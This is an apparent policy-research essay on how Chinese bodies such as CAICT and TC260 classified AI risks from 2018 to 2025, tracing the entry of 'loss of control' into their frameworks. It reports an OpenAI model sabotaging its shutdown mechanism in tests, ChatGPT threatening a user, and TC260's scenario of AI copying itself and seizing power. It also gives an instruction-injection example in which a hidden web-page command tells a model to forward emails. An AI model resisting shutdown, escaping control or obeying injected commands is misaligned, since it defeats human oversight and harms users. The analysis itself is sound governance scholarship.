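Long-term risk does appear in the policy recommendations of the 2021 white paper by CAICT and JD. According to CSET's summary, the white paper advised caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks people can. The tone had changed since 2018, when the project team recommended joint international research to promote progress towards general intelligence. However, the white paper did not add AGI as a sixth hazard or add a sixth property to address it. Advising caution about research is also weaker evidence of concern about long-term risk than a warning about loss of control would be, because it can have other motives, such as avoiding waste.

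The other recommendations were more legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and wider use of federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data. Differential privacy adds random noise to results to prevent anyone from inferring an individual's data. CSET describes both techniques as protection against cyberattacks, but Wei and colleagues had more accurately classed them as privacy techniques.

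### One hazard from 2018 to 2021: the unexplainable algorithm

In 2018 the project team had treated "black-box" algorithms as a defect of immature technology and proposed standards and testing.

Two years later, Wei and colleagues turned the problem into two goals. One was explainable behaviour, so that engineers could find and repair defects. The other was traceable incidents, because ordinary audits could not find the cause of an accident inside a neural network. They also described three kinds of technique:

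- **Self-explaining models** have rules that a person can read. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of if-then choices.
- **Global explanations** describe how a whole model works, sometimes by training a smaller, simpler model to copy it.
- **Local explanations** estimate how much each feature of one input affected one result.

According to the paper, there was no known quantitative method for evaluating explainability, so testers still relied on people's impressions of whether an explanation was clear. The paper described this lack of a credible measure as the field's outstanding bottleneck.

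In 2020 explainability mainly benefited engineers who needed to repair a system. In 2021 it became one of the three core issues of trustworthy AI, and transparency joined it in the list of properties. By 2023, when Wang's slides set the "algorithmic black box" against the user's right to know, explainability also benefited customers who wanted an answer.

This change has a real benefit, because someone refused a loan has a reason to ask for an explanation and the lender has techniques for producing one. But the original hazard was that people might rely on a system whose reasoning they could not check, and an explanation can satisfy the customer without removing that hazard. For example, a lender's decision tree might refuse anyone who has moved house twice in a year. That rule is transparent, but it may still be a poor and unfair guide to who repays. For a neural network in a driverless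 car, a chart of the pixels that influenced its last decision may help investigators after a crash, but a regulator can't use it beforehand to determine whether the car is safe. A hazard can also be a reason not to use a system at all. When it is replaced by a property such as explainability, which comes in degrees, nobody can say when a product has too little of it without a way to measure it.

### Two frameworks side by side in 2022

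CAICT kept its security framework alongside the trustworthy AI framework. The Chinese text of its 2022 general white paper, *人工智能白皮书（2022 年）*, has a diagram of each, two pages apart.

CAICT's 2025 report cites a 2022 edition of the AI Security Framework, but the evidence favours a single edition from 2020. The framework's cover gives December 2020, and the book's bibliography dates it to 9 December. The year 2022 may come from the first diagram, which dates from that year and is also titled 人工智能安全框架, or it may simply be an error. CAICT also published a white paper on "AI frameworks" in February 2022, but CSET notes that it concerns learning frameworks such as TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. There is no good evidence that CAICT revised the framework's risks or capability levels in 2022.

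CAICT's general white paper, the *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)*, describes three dimensions of AI's future in its preface: technological innovation, engineering practice, and "trustworthiness and safety" (可信安全), in CSET's translation. The third means putting governance principles into practice throughout a system's life cycle. Neither this preface nor the 2021 one mentions loss of control (失控) or alignment. Short prefaces can leave out a great deal, but these two state what CAICT considered most important, and that did not include loss of control, which had appeared in a heading in December 2020.

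## 2022 to mid-2024: generative models and the risk of what they produce

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, CAICT and JD Explore Academy published a white paper on AI-generated content, *人工智能生成内容（AIGC）白皮书* (2022). AIGC is the usual abbreviation in China for AI-generated text, speech, images and video. CAICT and JD wrote about it mainly as a business opportunity. They praised speech recognition that helped reporters at the 2022 Winter Olympics finish articles in two minutes, according to a partial English translation by CSIS, an American think tank.

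A later chapter lists the problems:

- Immature technology: opaque algorithms, models that small disturbances can upset, bias and discrimination, and output that still looks or sounds mechanical.
- Unprepared companies: weak content moderation, poor management of the technology, and little ability to foresee risks or respond to them.
- Incomplete rules: too little policy support for the industry, unclear copyright, and fake content that regulators find hard to trace.

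CAICT had already covered opacity, instability and bias in its work on trustworthy AI. Copyright was a newer concern, and the question here was whether anyone could own a work made by a machine. A Beijing court had supported the view that no one could, while a Shenzhen court had protected an article written by Tencent's software.

By then, CAICT and JD were also worried about what AI systems would publish. Companies usually checked the output with software and then had people review it. The software raised too many false alarms, and many companies outsourced the human review, which had no common industry standard. Illegal or false material could therefore slip through.

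They expected AI to move from assisting human creators to creating independently, and looked forward to a metaverse that would generate, develop and update itself. They did not treat autonomy as a danger, and neither 失控 (loss of control) nor 对齐 (alignment) appears in their chapter on problems or in their recommendations. 可控 (controllable) appears in a heading about technical progress, where it seems to mean that an algorithm can produce the kind of content its user wants.

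### The 2023 rules made companies answer for output

In July 2023, CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法). Gao's *LLM应用安全探索*, a set of slides from Baidu's security team, quotes the articles on output. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene, violent, or false and harmful. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it.

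Article 17 also requires services that can sway public opinion or mobilise society to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. CAICT described the procedure in its blue paper on large-model governance (大模型治理蓝皮报告) of November 2023, which its Policy and Economy Institute wrote with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A company files its algorithm and links it to the products that use it, such as Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot. The filing describes the data, the model, the risks and the safeguards, and includes a self-assessment of the algorithm's security. If CAC approves the filing, the company receives a number that it must display on its app or website.

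By November 2023, CAC had issued 100 such numbers for generative AI algorithms, 54% of them for generating text. A year later, companies had filed 252 generative AI products, according to CAICT's AI Risk Governance Report. The first figure counts algorithms and the second products, so they don't give an exact growth rate, but they show that filing had become routine.

The assessment originated in a 2017 rule for online news services. According to CAICT, concern about content security is its "core starting point". The assessment therefore gives companies a strong reason to study their models' answers, but much less reason to study whether a model might resist being switched off.

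The measures also require companies to train models on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and give clear rules to the workers who label data. CAICT organized the middle chapter of the blue paper around data, intellectual property, ethics and content, and the measures impose specific duties in at least three of these four areas.

Still, the measures reinforced the concern with content more than they created it. CAICT had made information security a category in 2018, and the AIGC white paper came out ten months before the measures. In May 2023, TC260 put online ideological security first among the new risks of generative AI, ahead of data security and personal information. The concern also comes from the technology, because generative models produce content and their faults will appear in it regardless of the law.

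Economic policy probably mattered too. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* notes that Beijing saw a risk of missing out on AI's benefits and wanted generative AI to raise productivity. A company could filter its chatbot's answers and launch the product, but it would have found it much harder to prove that no future version could escape human control.

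### Twelve risks of large models

CAICT's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)*, which Jeffrey Ding translated for ChinAI, first lists risks from the technology's own defects, then risks to individuals, companies and society.

| Group | Risk in the blue paper | Compared with CAICT's lists of 2018 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical defects | Hallucination makes content untrustworthy | New |
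| Technical defects | "Emergence" makes a model's abilities uncontrollable | New |
| Technical defects | Weakness against attack leaves lasting security dangers | Old, with new attacks through prompts |
| Individuals | Information cocoons and unfairness | Bias is old |
| Individuals | Abuse violates dignity; overreliance holds people back | Abuse is old, overreliance new |
| Individuals | Emotional AI disrupts relationships | New |
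| Companies | Leaks of private data and trade secrets | Old, by a new route |
| Companies | Copyright infringement | New |
| Companies | New ways of collecting data threaten its security | Old, by a new route |
| Society | Job losses | Old |
| Society | A wider digital divide | New |
| Society | Deepfakes and adversarial attacks | Old |

A model hallucinates when it produces fluent text that is false or meaningless. CAICT traces hallucination to models inferring their output from probabilities, which can lead to an "overconfident" answer where the model is uncertain. For example, a model asked when a little-known poet was born might give 1871 a 12% chance and every other year less. It may then answer "1871" as confidently as it would give the date of a famous battle.

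The new attacks need little skill. A user can add an irregular string of characters to the end of a prompt to get past a model's filters and obtain an answer the company meant to block. In 2020, attackers needed altered images or access to training data.

Data could also leak in a new way, through what users typed into chatbots. CAICT cited South Korean press reports that Samsung's semiconductor staff had entered company data into ChatGPT several times within 20 days of being allowed to use it. On copyright, attention moved from who owns AI-generated work to the material used to train the models. Getty Images had sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion in January 2023, alleging that it took millions of pictures without permission.

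CAICT illustrated some of the old risks with old examples. To show how adversarial attacks threaten public safety, it described researchers who added slight noise to a picture of a stop sign so that a self-driving system mistook it for a speed limit sign. This is a failure of image recognition, but CAICT had defined large models a few pages earlier as language models. The length of the list therefore makes it seem that generative AI had changed the risks more than it had.

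The twelve entries also overlap. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot why a local factory closed, and it falsely answers that the mayor took a bribe to close it. If the model hallucinated the bribe, the fault is a technical defect. If the resident used a trick prompt to get the answer, the fault is weakness against attack. The damage to the mayor's reputation is a harm to an individual, and if someone spreads the story to start a riot, it becomes a danger to society.

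In one such case, ChatGPT falsely claimed that Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had harassed students on a trip to Alaska. CAICT listed this under malicious use, although nothing in its account suggests that a user acted maliciously.

The cause matters less to the company that runs the chatbot. The bribery story may fall under the ban on false and harmful information, and if the story is illegal, the company must stop its model from repeating it. The rules also forbid some answers that are not false. If the chatbot urged residents to overthrow the government, Article 4 would ban the answer as incitement to subversion.

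### Loss of control as a source of bad content

The blue paper has two passages on models that exceed human control. The first is the entry on emergence (涌现), in which a model above a certain size does well at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. CAICT argued that these new abilities are sudden, unpredictable and uncontrollable because nobody can tell in advance where that threshold lies. The entry's only example is ChatGPT threatening to reveal a user's address and damage their reputation after the user deliberately "angered" it. CAICT added that many AI researchers warn that a sufficiently powerful model could surpass human intelligence, become the dominant force on Earth and cause a catastrophe.

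CAICT itself made the claim about uncontrollable abilities, under a heading, but attributed the warning of catastrophe to unnamed researchers. The evidence is weak because a threatening message shows that a model wrote something its developers did not want, not that it could carry out the threat or that its size had given it an unexpected ability. The argument also does not establish that unpredictable abilities are uncontrollable, since a developer who cannot foresee an ability can still test for it after training and withhold the model.

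The danger described in the entry on emergence grows as models become more capable, whereas in 2018 CAICT had blamed immature technology and malicious people. CAICT still listed emergence with hallucination under technical defects, as if a new ability were a fault to be repaired. Elsewhere in the blue paper, it welcomed large models as a "forerunner" of general intelligence.

The second passage opens the section on ethics: "Going beyond human control is a typical ethical risk of large models." CAICT then uses the word 失控 ("loss of control") and attributes the risk largely to emergence. No known earlier CAICT passage names loss of control as a risk of large models, but CAICT published a good deal in 2023, so one may exist. The blue paper came out in the same month as the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, and describes it.

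CAICT wrote that a model that exceeds human control (失控, "loss of control") may generate content that carries ethical risks and does not obey human values. By that standard, a chatbot that calls for an uprising has gone out of control even if the company running it can still switch it off. CAICT used the language of machines escaping human power, but the harm it described was unacceptable output.

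No threshold or specific duty followed. CAICT suggested filing, assessment and the tracing of generated content as measures against both abuse and "uncontrollable" products. But it reported that existing tests mostly measured language, knowledge and reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and that testers had no common set of indicators. One Chinese model came tenth in one ranking and near the top in another. CAICT's own AI Safety Benchmark did not appear until April 2024. The blue paper does include a way to stop a system, but it is Microsoft's proposal for a "safety brake" on AI that controls critical infrastructure.

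The Policy and Economy Institute remained open to large models despite the warning. It also wrote CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), which lists more than 50 large models that Chinese provincial and local governments had deployed. CSET, which translated the report, was more worried about the governments than the models. It noted that many of the governments wanted to detect and suppress social disturbances early, and suspected that the models were strengthening state surveillance.

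### Value alignment as the remedy

CAICT presented value alignment (价值对齐) as an important solution to the ethical problems of large models. It defined the term broadly, to cover a system's abilities as well as its behaviour. The 2018 project team had asked only for institutions and norms to bring AI closer to human values. CAICT now described methods that work on the model: removing harmful material from the training data, training the model on people's judgements, and testing and filtering its output.

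The best known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Developers train a basic model. People then rank several of its answers to the same question, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones ranked highly. They repeat the process as the model improves. In the factory example, people would rank "I have no reliable information about this" above the answer that invented a bribe.

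CAICT noted three weaknesses in training with human feedback: it becomes very expensive for more complex models, trainers' own values influence their rankings, and nobody yet knows how to keep a system in line with human values over the long term. The last is closest to the fear of losing control of a more capable system, but CAICT gave it one sentence. The factory example shows another limit, because trainers who know nothing about the factory may prefer the fluent but false answer.

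CAICT's examples used the word "alignment" very broadly. The section includes a box on a medical algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted their needs from past spending. It also mentions a dataset from the broadcaster Phoenix TV that is meant to align AI with Chinese culture. As proof that governments had written value alignment into policy, CAICT cited a draft EU ban on real-time remote biometric identification and the US order requiring developers of high-risk models to share safety test results. Sharing test results could help reveal a misaligned model, but the EU ban restricts how people use a technology, even if it does exactly what its users want.

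The blue paper gave a definition of alignment and a set of techniques for it, but no test of whether a model is aligned enough. CAICT also did not yet make misalignment a separate risk category. It later did so in the report dated 2025, under the name "value alignment lapses".

### Other departments, other lists

Three more CAICT publications followed in December 2023, and their prefaces give much shorter lists of risks:

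- On the trustworthiness of large models (大模型可信赖研究报告), CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute and the AI company SenseTime named security vulnerabilities, privacy leaks, weakness against attack, bias and discrimination, and infringement and misuse.
- On AI ethics governance (人工智能伦理治理研究报告), CAICT's centres for intellectual property and technology ethics named bias and discrimination, invasion of privacy, unclear responsibility, and the spread of false content.
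- In its white paper on global digital governance (全球数字治理白皮书), CAICT named ethical bias, false information, privacy leaks and copyright infringement.

These lists show only what each team put first. But one month after the Policy and Economy Institute called going beyond human control a typical ethical risk, CAICT's ethics specialists did not include it among the challenges they named at the start of their report, so the blue paper's language had not become standard at CAICT.

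The white paper on digital governance comes closer in tone. In it, CAICT wrote that the leap in frontier AI had raised alarm about safety. It described the technology as having both civilian and military uses, with dangers that are hard to predict and transfers that are hard to monitor. CAICT used these traits to explain why bias, false information and the other familiar risks were getting worse, though they could also support a warning about weapons or runaway systems.

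In 2024 CAICT joined Alibaba Cloud and about thirty other organisations in a report on large-model security (大模型安全研究报告). Its preface separates existing AI risks that large models aggravate from new ones, which are hallucination, instruction injection and cyberattacks that people without expertise can carry out. In an instruction injection, an attacker hides a command in text that the model will read, such as a command in a web page to forward the user's emails. The preface describes large models as a step from specialised towards general intelligence, but it does not list emergence among the new risks. The main framework covers both the security of the models and their use as security tools, the same pairing that CAICT made in 2018.

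## 2023 to 2025: how international and Chinese state documents spoke of loss of control

Two weeks before the Bletchley meeting in Britain, Xi Jinping launched an initiative that called for AI to remain under human control, a phrase a Chinese expert committee had used in 2021. CAICT's blue paper of November 2023 described the Bletchley Declaration, but its warning about models beyond human control may have come from these earlier Chinese statements instead.

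### International statements, from Bletchley to Shanghai

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It explained that these models' capabilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. CAICT made much the same argument about emergence that month. The declaration's "issues of control" were accidents, in which a model does something its makers did not intend, and it did not discuss whether people could stop the model.

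The joint statement that ministers issued in Seoul in May 2024 went further. It listed ways a model might "evade human oversight", such as getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. In these cases the danger comes from the system's own autonomy. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign the statement, so the statement is weaker evidence of Chinese official thinking than the Bletchley Declaration. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed separate safety commitments at the summit.

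The Bletchley governments also commissioned a scientific report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The interim version of May 2024 described loss of control as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. The full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. Its official Chinese translation uses 失控 (loss of control) for a hypothetical situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems start to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

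The last condition makes Bengio's definition much narrower than the one Li Qiang proposed in the Tsinghua glossary. If a trading program ignores its limits for ten minutes until an engineer cuts the power, it meets Li's definition because it has failed to operate as people intended. It does not meet Bengio's, because the engineer had a clear way to regain control.

Bengio and his co-authors reported broad agreement that existing systems could not cause such a loss of control. Experts disagreed about whether it would happen in the next several years. Some thought it unlikely, some thought it likely, and others thought it moderately likely but worth attention because the harm could be so severe. Since the interim report, AI had made modest progress in abilities that a system might need to escape control, including using computers autonomously, gaining unauthorised access to digital systems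 and finding ways around human oversight. Bengio and his co-authors classified loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable answers and bias.

Chinese experts helped produce this report, so it is imprecise to call its ideas foreign. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences represented China on the advisory panel, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University were senior advisers. One of the writers came from Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

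Yao also took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or unduly increase its own power. In their Venice statement of September 2024, they warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and asked countries to prepare for emergencies.

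By July 2025, the signatories of the Shanghai statement believed that some existing systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They called for red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference. At the conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. His briefing shows that a scientist with this concern had access to China's leaders, but not that he persuaded them.

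### Human control in Chinese policy texts

In September 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for AI. These gave people the right to stop an AI system at any time and required that AI always remain under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The wording clearly refers to human power over a machine, and it predates Bletchley by two years.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023, repeated the phrase about human control. It said developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, but it did not describe how people might lose control or how they could stop a system. It also called in general terms for improving AI's safety, reliability, controllability (可控性) and fairness. CAICT used this vaguer passage in the foreword to its December 2024 report.

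TC260, the national standards committee, was more specific in February 2024. In its security requirements for generative AI services, it advised caution about systems that might deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. But according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a draft standard on the subject in May 2024 did not specify long-term risks. A different TC260 document included them again that September.

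Between these two documents, the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum in July 2024. Its decision called for a system of AI safety supervision (人工智能安全监管制度), in a passage on public safety that also covers biosecurity and network security. This gave ministries and their institutes a good reason to work on AI safety. But the decision did not mention loss of control, and such a system could deal with fraud or illegal content instead.

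CAICT opens its report dated 2025 with the State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025, which are similar in this respect. The opinions name opaque models, hallucination and algorithmic discrimination as risks to prevent. If CAICT followed them closely, it would have had little reason to add loss of human control over machines to its own list of risks.

### The loss-of-control entries in Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0

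TC260 described such machines in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, released on 9 September 2024. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Both are guidance, and CAC, the internet regulator, oversaw the work.

Framework 1.0 covers two kinds of loss of control. In the first, improper use or an outside attack makes a system fail in a field such as finance or transport. CAICT had described this kind of accident in 2020. The second, listed under ethical risks, is a future contest between AI and humanity for control. TC260 revised this second entry.

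| | Framework 1.0 (September 2024) | Framework 2.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | AI becoming uncontrollable in the future | Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control |
| Cause | Fast development of AI | A sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence |
| What the AI does | Acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and tries to take control from humans | The same steps |
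| Place in the classification | Ethical risks, within the risks of AI applications | "Derivative" risks, a new third category |
| Related measures | Emergency controls in key sectors; human control by users in those sectors | Circuit breakers, "one-click control", human final decisions and regular tests by developers |

The scenario barely changed. The new cause, a sudden jump in ability, matters because a gradual increase gives testers time to notice it. If a company tests a model every six months and the model's ability jumps in the second month, the model may run for four months before anyone tests it again. Even so, TC260 relied partly on regular tests.

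The new heading also gives self-awareness more prominence, which makes the risk harder to study because developers have no accepted test for self-awareness. They can test whether a system copies itself or acquires resources, but neither ability requires awareness. A computer worm can do the first and a trading program can do the second without being aware of anything. The International AI Safety Report leaves awareness out of its definition of loss of control, which depends only on whether people have control.

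The measures changed more. In version 1.0, TC260 offered two technical responses to ethical risks. One was to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, which would not address a model that copies itself. The other was emergency management for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors, so an experimental model in a company's laboratory could fall outside it. TC260 also wanted developers to register systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, but it gave no figure.

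Version 2.0 has a separate principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control (可信应用、防范失控), which aims to avert threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes an appendix that asks for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. TC260 suggests circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations.

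A stop button would work better in the first steps of TC260's scenario than in the later ones. If a system has copied itself from its developer's server to four rented machines, shutting down the server stops only one of the five copies. The developer would have to stop the system before it copied itself, or also have a way to find and disable the copies.

Searching 2.0 for 失控 can be misleading, because the entry on machines that escape human control uses a different expression, 脱离人类控制. The word 失控 appears in the heading on loss of control over weapons knowledge, a danger that TC260 had classified in 1.0 as misuse of dual-use technology. The word therefore spread partly because TC260 relabelled an older risk.

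Translation can also make the measures sound stricter. In the passage on testing for loss of control, the Chinese text quoted by Tsinghua CISS reads "developers regularly carry out tests" (开发者定期进行测试). The English version beside it reads "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing", although the framework is not binding.

The new third category covers the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* includes AI self-awareness in this category but wrongly says the category was already in version 1.0, which has only inherent and application risks. A system seizing control is unlike job losses because the cause would lie in the model itself, so "inherent risk" would fit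 at least as well.

TC260 also introduced five levels of risk, based on how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Sheehan and Singer found this scheme still rather general, but noted that only ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would.

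That may not apply equally to every risk. TC260's plans for future standards in early 2025 included frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Yet on 22 September 2025, one week after releasing 2.0, TC260 published guidelines on AI emergencies that did not explicitly address frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. The guidelines may have been nearly finished before 2.0 was released, so the omission does not prove that TC260 had lost interest in these risks.

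### Borrowing from abroad or following Beijing

CAICT's categories may have changed because it took the idea of loss of control from international debate, or because it followed Chinese policy, as a ministry's institute would be expected to do. Arranging its publications and the international and Chinese state documents by date rules out some possible sources.

| Date | Text | Sense of control or loss of control |
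|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | CAICT's AI Security Framework | Mainly malfunction; a human operator should stay in charge |
| September 2021 | Chinese ethical norms | Human ability to stop a system |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | General call for human control |
| Early November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Accidental loss of control |
| November 2023 | CAICT's blue paper | Exceeding human control, mainly through unacceptable content |
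| February 2024 | TC260's requirements for generative AI | Deception and self-copying |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement; interim scientific report | Autonomy; society unable to constrain AI |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Supervision of AI safety, with no mention of loss of control |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Accident; autonomous AI seizing control |
| 16 September 2024 | Venice statement | Catastrophic loss of human control |
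| December 2024 | CAICT's AI Risk Governance Report | Includes failure while a system runs |
| January 2025 | Full International AI Safety Report | No clear way to regain control |
| July 2025 | Shanghai statement | Existing AI undermining its makers' control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Autonomous AI; human ability to stop it |
| January 2026 | CAICT's report dated 2025 | Includes failures of value alignment |

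CAICT used 失控 in a heading three years before Bletchley and almost four years before Framework 1.0, so neither can be the source of the word. Framework 1.0 also came too late to influence the 2023 blue paper. Framework 1.0 and the interim scientific report could both have influenced CAICT's December 2024 report, but the full scientific report could not, because it came out a month later. However, CAICT might never have read the earlier texts, and it might have seen unpublished drafts of the later ones.

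Shared wording is stronger evidence of borrowing when the wording is unusual. Chinese officials use "safe, reliable and controllable" so often that its appearance in a CAICT report shows little more than familiarity with official language. The five steps in TC260's scenario are much more distinctive. If CAICT listed the same five in the same order, it would probably have copied them from TC260 or from a source both used.

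Part of that scenario has a foreign precedent. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that an outside group had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and TC260 put the same two abilities at the start of its list. The scientists in Beijing had also warned about self-copying and the pursuit of power six months before Framework 1.0. But TC260 did more than translate foreign texts. It gave self-awareness more prominence in Framework 2.0, although the Bletchley and Seoul warnings did not include it and the International AI Safety Report had already defined loss of control without it.

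CAICT may also have influenced TC260. CAICT wrote about inherent security (内生安全) and circuit breakers in 2020, well before TC260's frameworks used either idea. CAICT experts have sat on TC260 working groups, so some of the same people may have written documents for both bodies.

TC260 expanded its measures against loss of control after 2024, when Western governments were reportedly giving safety less attention. In *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in Global AI Governance", 2026), Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University argue that these governments had begun to play down safety. They point to the Paris summit of February 2025, which stressed innovation and investment, and to the new names that Britain and the United States gave their AI safety institutes. If Chinese institutions had simply been following foreign governments, they should have mentioned loss of control less. They could still have been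 following scientists, whose warnings became stronger. Yao and colleagues openly draw on scientific evidence when they cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs.

The domestic explanation doesn't easily account for the content. The highest-level texts of 2024 and 2025, the Third Plenum decision and the "AI+" opinions, don't mention loss of control. The detailed scenario comes from TC260, which ranks well below the Central Committee and the State Council. Sheehan and Singer report that laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0 of its framework. Some of those experts probably knew the international research, so foreign ideas could have reached CAICT through a domestic document.

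China may have adopted the language for diplomatic reasons. TC260 said it wrote 1.0 to carry out Xi's global initiative, and it published both versions in English. But Sheehan and Singer think the main audience for 2.0 is domestic. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, rather than at the United Nations a week later, and Chinese standards bodies had already begun to act on 1.0. Sheehan and Singer also think Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, and that binding rules will continue to prioritize control of political content.

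The two explanations probably account for different parts of CAICT's change. International research, whose authors included Chinese scientists, supplied much of the detailed scenario. Chinese policy made it easier for a ministry institute to formally include the risk in its classification. Everyone may also have been responding to the same change in technology, as companies were building agents that could act without step-by-step instructions. CAICT and TC260 could then have reached similar conclusions without either copying the other.

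Chinese officials have since gone further. TC260 had published Framework 3.0 by late September 2026, and China's AI regulator flagged loss-of-control risks that month, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Both came about eight months after CAICT's report, which is dated 2025, so they cannot have influenced its wording. But they make it less likely that the entries in versions 1.0 and 2.0 were a passing concern of one standards committee.

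## December 2024: loss of control in the AI Risk Governance Report

CAICT's AI Risk Governance Report (人工智能风险治理报告), published in December 2024, does not make loss of control (失控) a risk category, and the term appears only three times in the running text. By then, several documents had discussed loss of control, including the Bletchley Declaration and the interim international scientific report, which CAICT cited, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which it did not.

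### Inherent and derived risk

CAICT divides AI risk into inherent risk (内生安全), which arises inside the system, and derived risk (衍生安全), which arises from the system's use. It sorts derived risk by who is harmed.

| Group | Part or level | Risks | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Data | Harmful or poisoned training data, careless labelling, leaks of sensitive information | X's privacy policy of November 2024, which allowed outside partners to train AI on users' information |
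| Inherent | Algorithms and models | Results nobody can explain, attacks through prompts, theft of a model's parameters | None |
| Inherent | Software and infrastructure | Backdoors and other vulnerabilities | Flaws in LocalAI and other open-source projects in October 2024 |
| Derived | Individuals and organisations | Leaks through users' input, copyright infringement, crime, false information | A deepfake fraud in Hong Kong that involved HK$200 million |
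| Derived | State and society | Disturbed public opinion, threats to political security, changes in employment | An IMF estimate that AI will affect 40% of jobs in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries |
| Derived | Humanity | Energy use and carbon emissions, misuse for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | OpenAI's admission in September 2024 that its o1 model increased the risk of misuse |

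The division helps a company decide what to fix. If a clerk pastes a customer list into a public chatbot, the leak is a derived risk because the clerk misused a working product, and the company can train its staff or block such uploads. The leak is an inherent risk if a developer trains a model on the same list and the model later outputs it to a stranger, in which case the developer has to clean the data.

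CAICT also claims that inherent risks spread as people interact with AI, causing privacy leaks, job losses and unsustainable development. This is true of the model that reproduces the list, but less true of jobs and weapons, where the harm can come from a system that works well. For example, a translation program replaces translators because its translations are good, and a chatbot is useful to a poisoner only if its chemistry is correct.

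### Where the six risks of 2018 went

CAICT's 2024 classification still covers most of the 2018 list, but under different headings.

| Category in 2018 | Place in 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Network security | Software and infrastructure | It moved from first on the list to last among the inherent risks |
| Data security | Data | It now comes first, and CAICT splits leaks between inherent and derived risk |
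| Algorithm security | Algorithms and models | Prompt attacks and stolen parameters joined the "black box" |
| Information security | No heading of its own | Harmful output went mainly to data, false information to derived risk |
| Societal security | State and society | Employment stayed, physical injury dropped out |
| National security | State and society | Public opinion and political security stayed, military operations dropped out |
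| None | Humanity | Energy use was new, and weapons of mass destruction gained a place |

The order may have changed because a different CAICT department, the AI Research Institute, wrote the 2024 report, rather than because CAICT changed its view. The institute said it was building on the 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and did not mention the 2018 list.

Information security no longer has its own heading, even though bad content had dominated CAICT's work in 2023. Both groups of risks still cover such content. Illegal text that a model produces because of poor labelling counts as a data risk, while using the model to spread a false story counts as a risk to individuals or society.

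CAICT also wrote more mildly about employment than it had in 2018. It had then feared ethical harm and danger to personal safety, but now expected a "deep adjustment" in which some jobs disappear and new kinds of work appear. The text of the classification no longer mentions physical injury or military operations. Their absence is relevant to loss of control because a driverless car or an armed drone could kill someone by going out of control in the everyday sense.

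The level for humanity is the largest addition, since the highest level in 2018 was the nation. Machines that escape human control would clearly fit at this new level, but CAICT listed only energy use, carbon emissions and weapons there. The weapons risk comes from people misusing a model's abilities, so the model may be doing what its user wants.

### Five passages on control

The report uses 失控 ("loss of control") three times, and two other passages describe related worries about autonomy and supervision. CAICT makes a claim in its own voice in only one of these five places.

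| Claim | Whose claim | Where CAICT puts it | Cause or evidence | Advice to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
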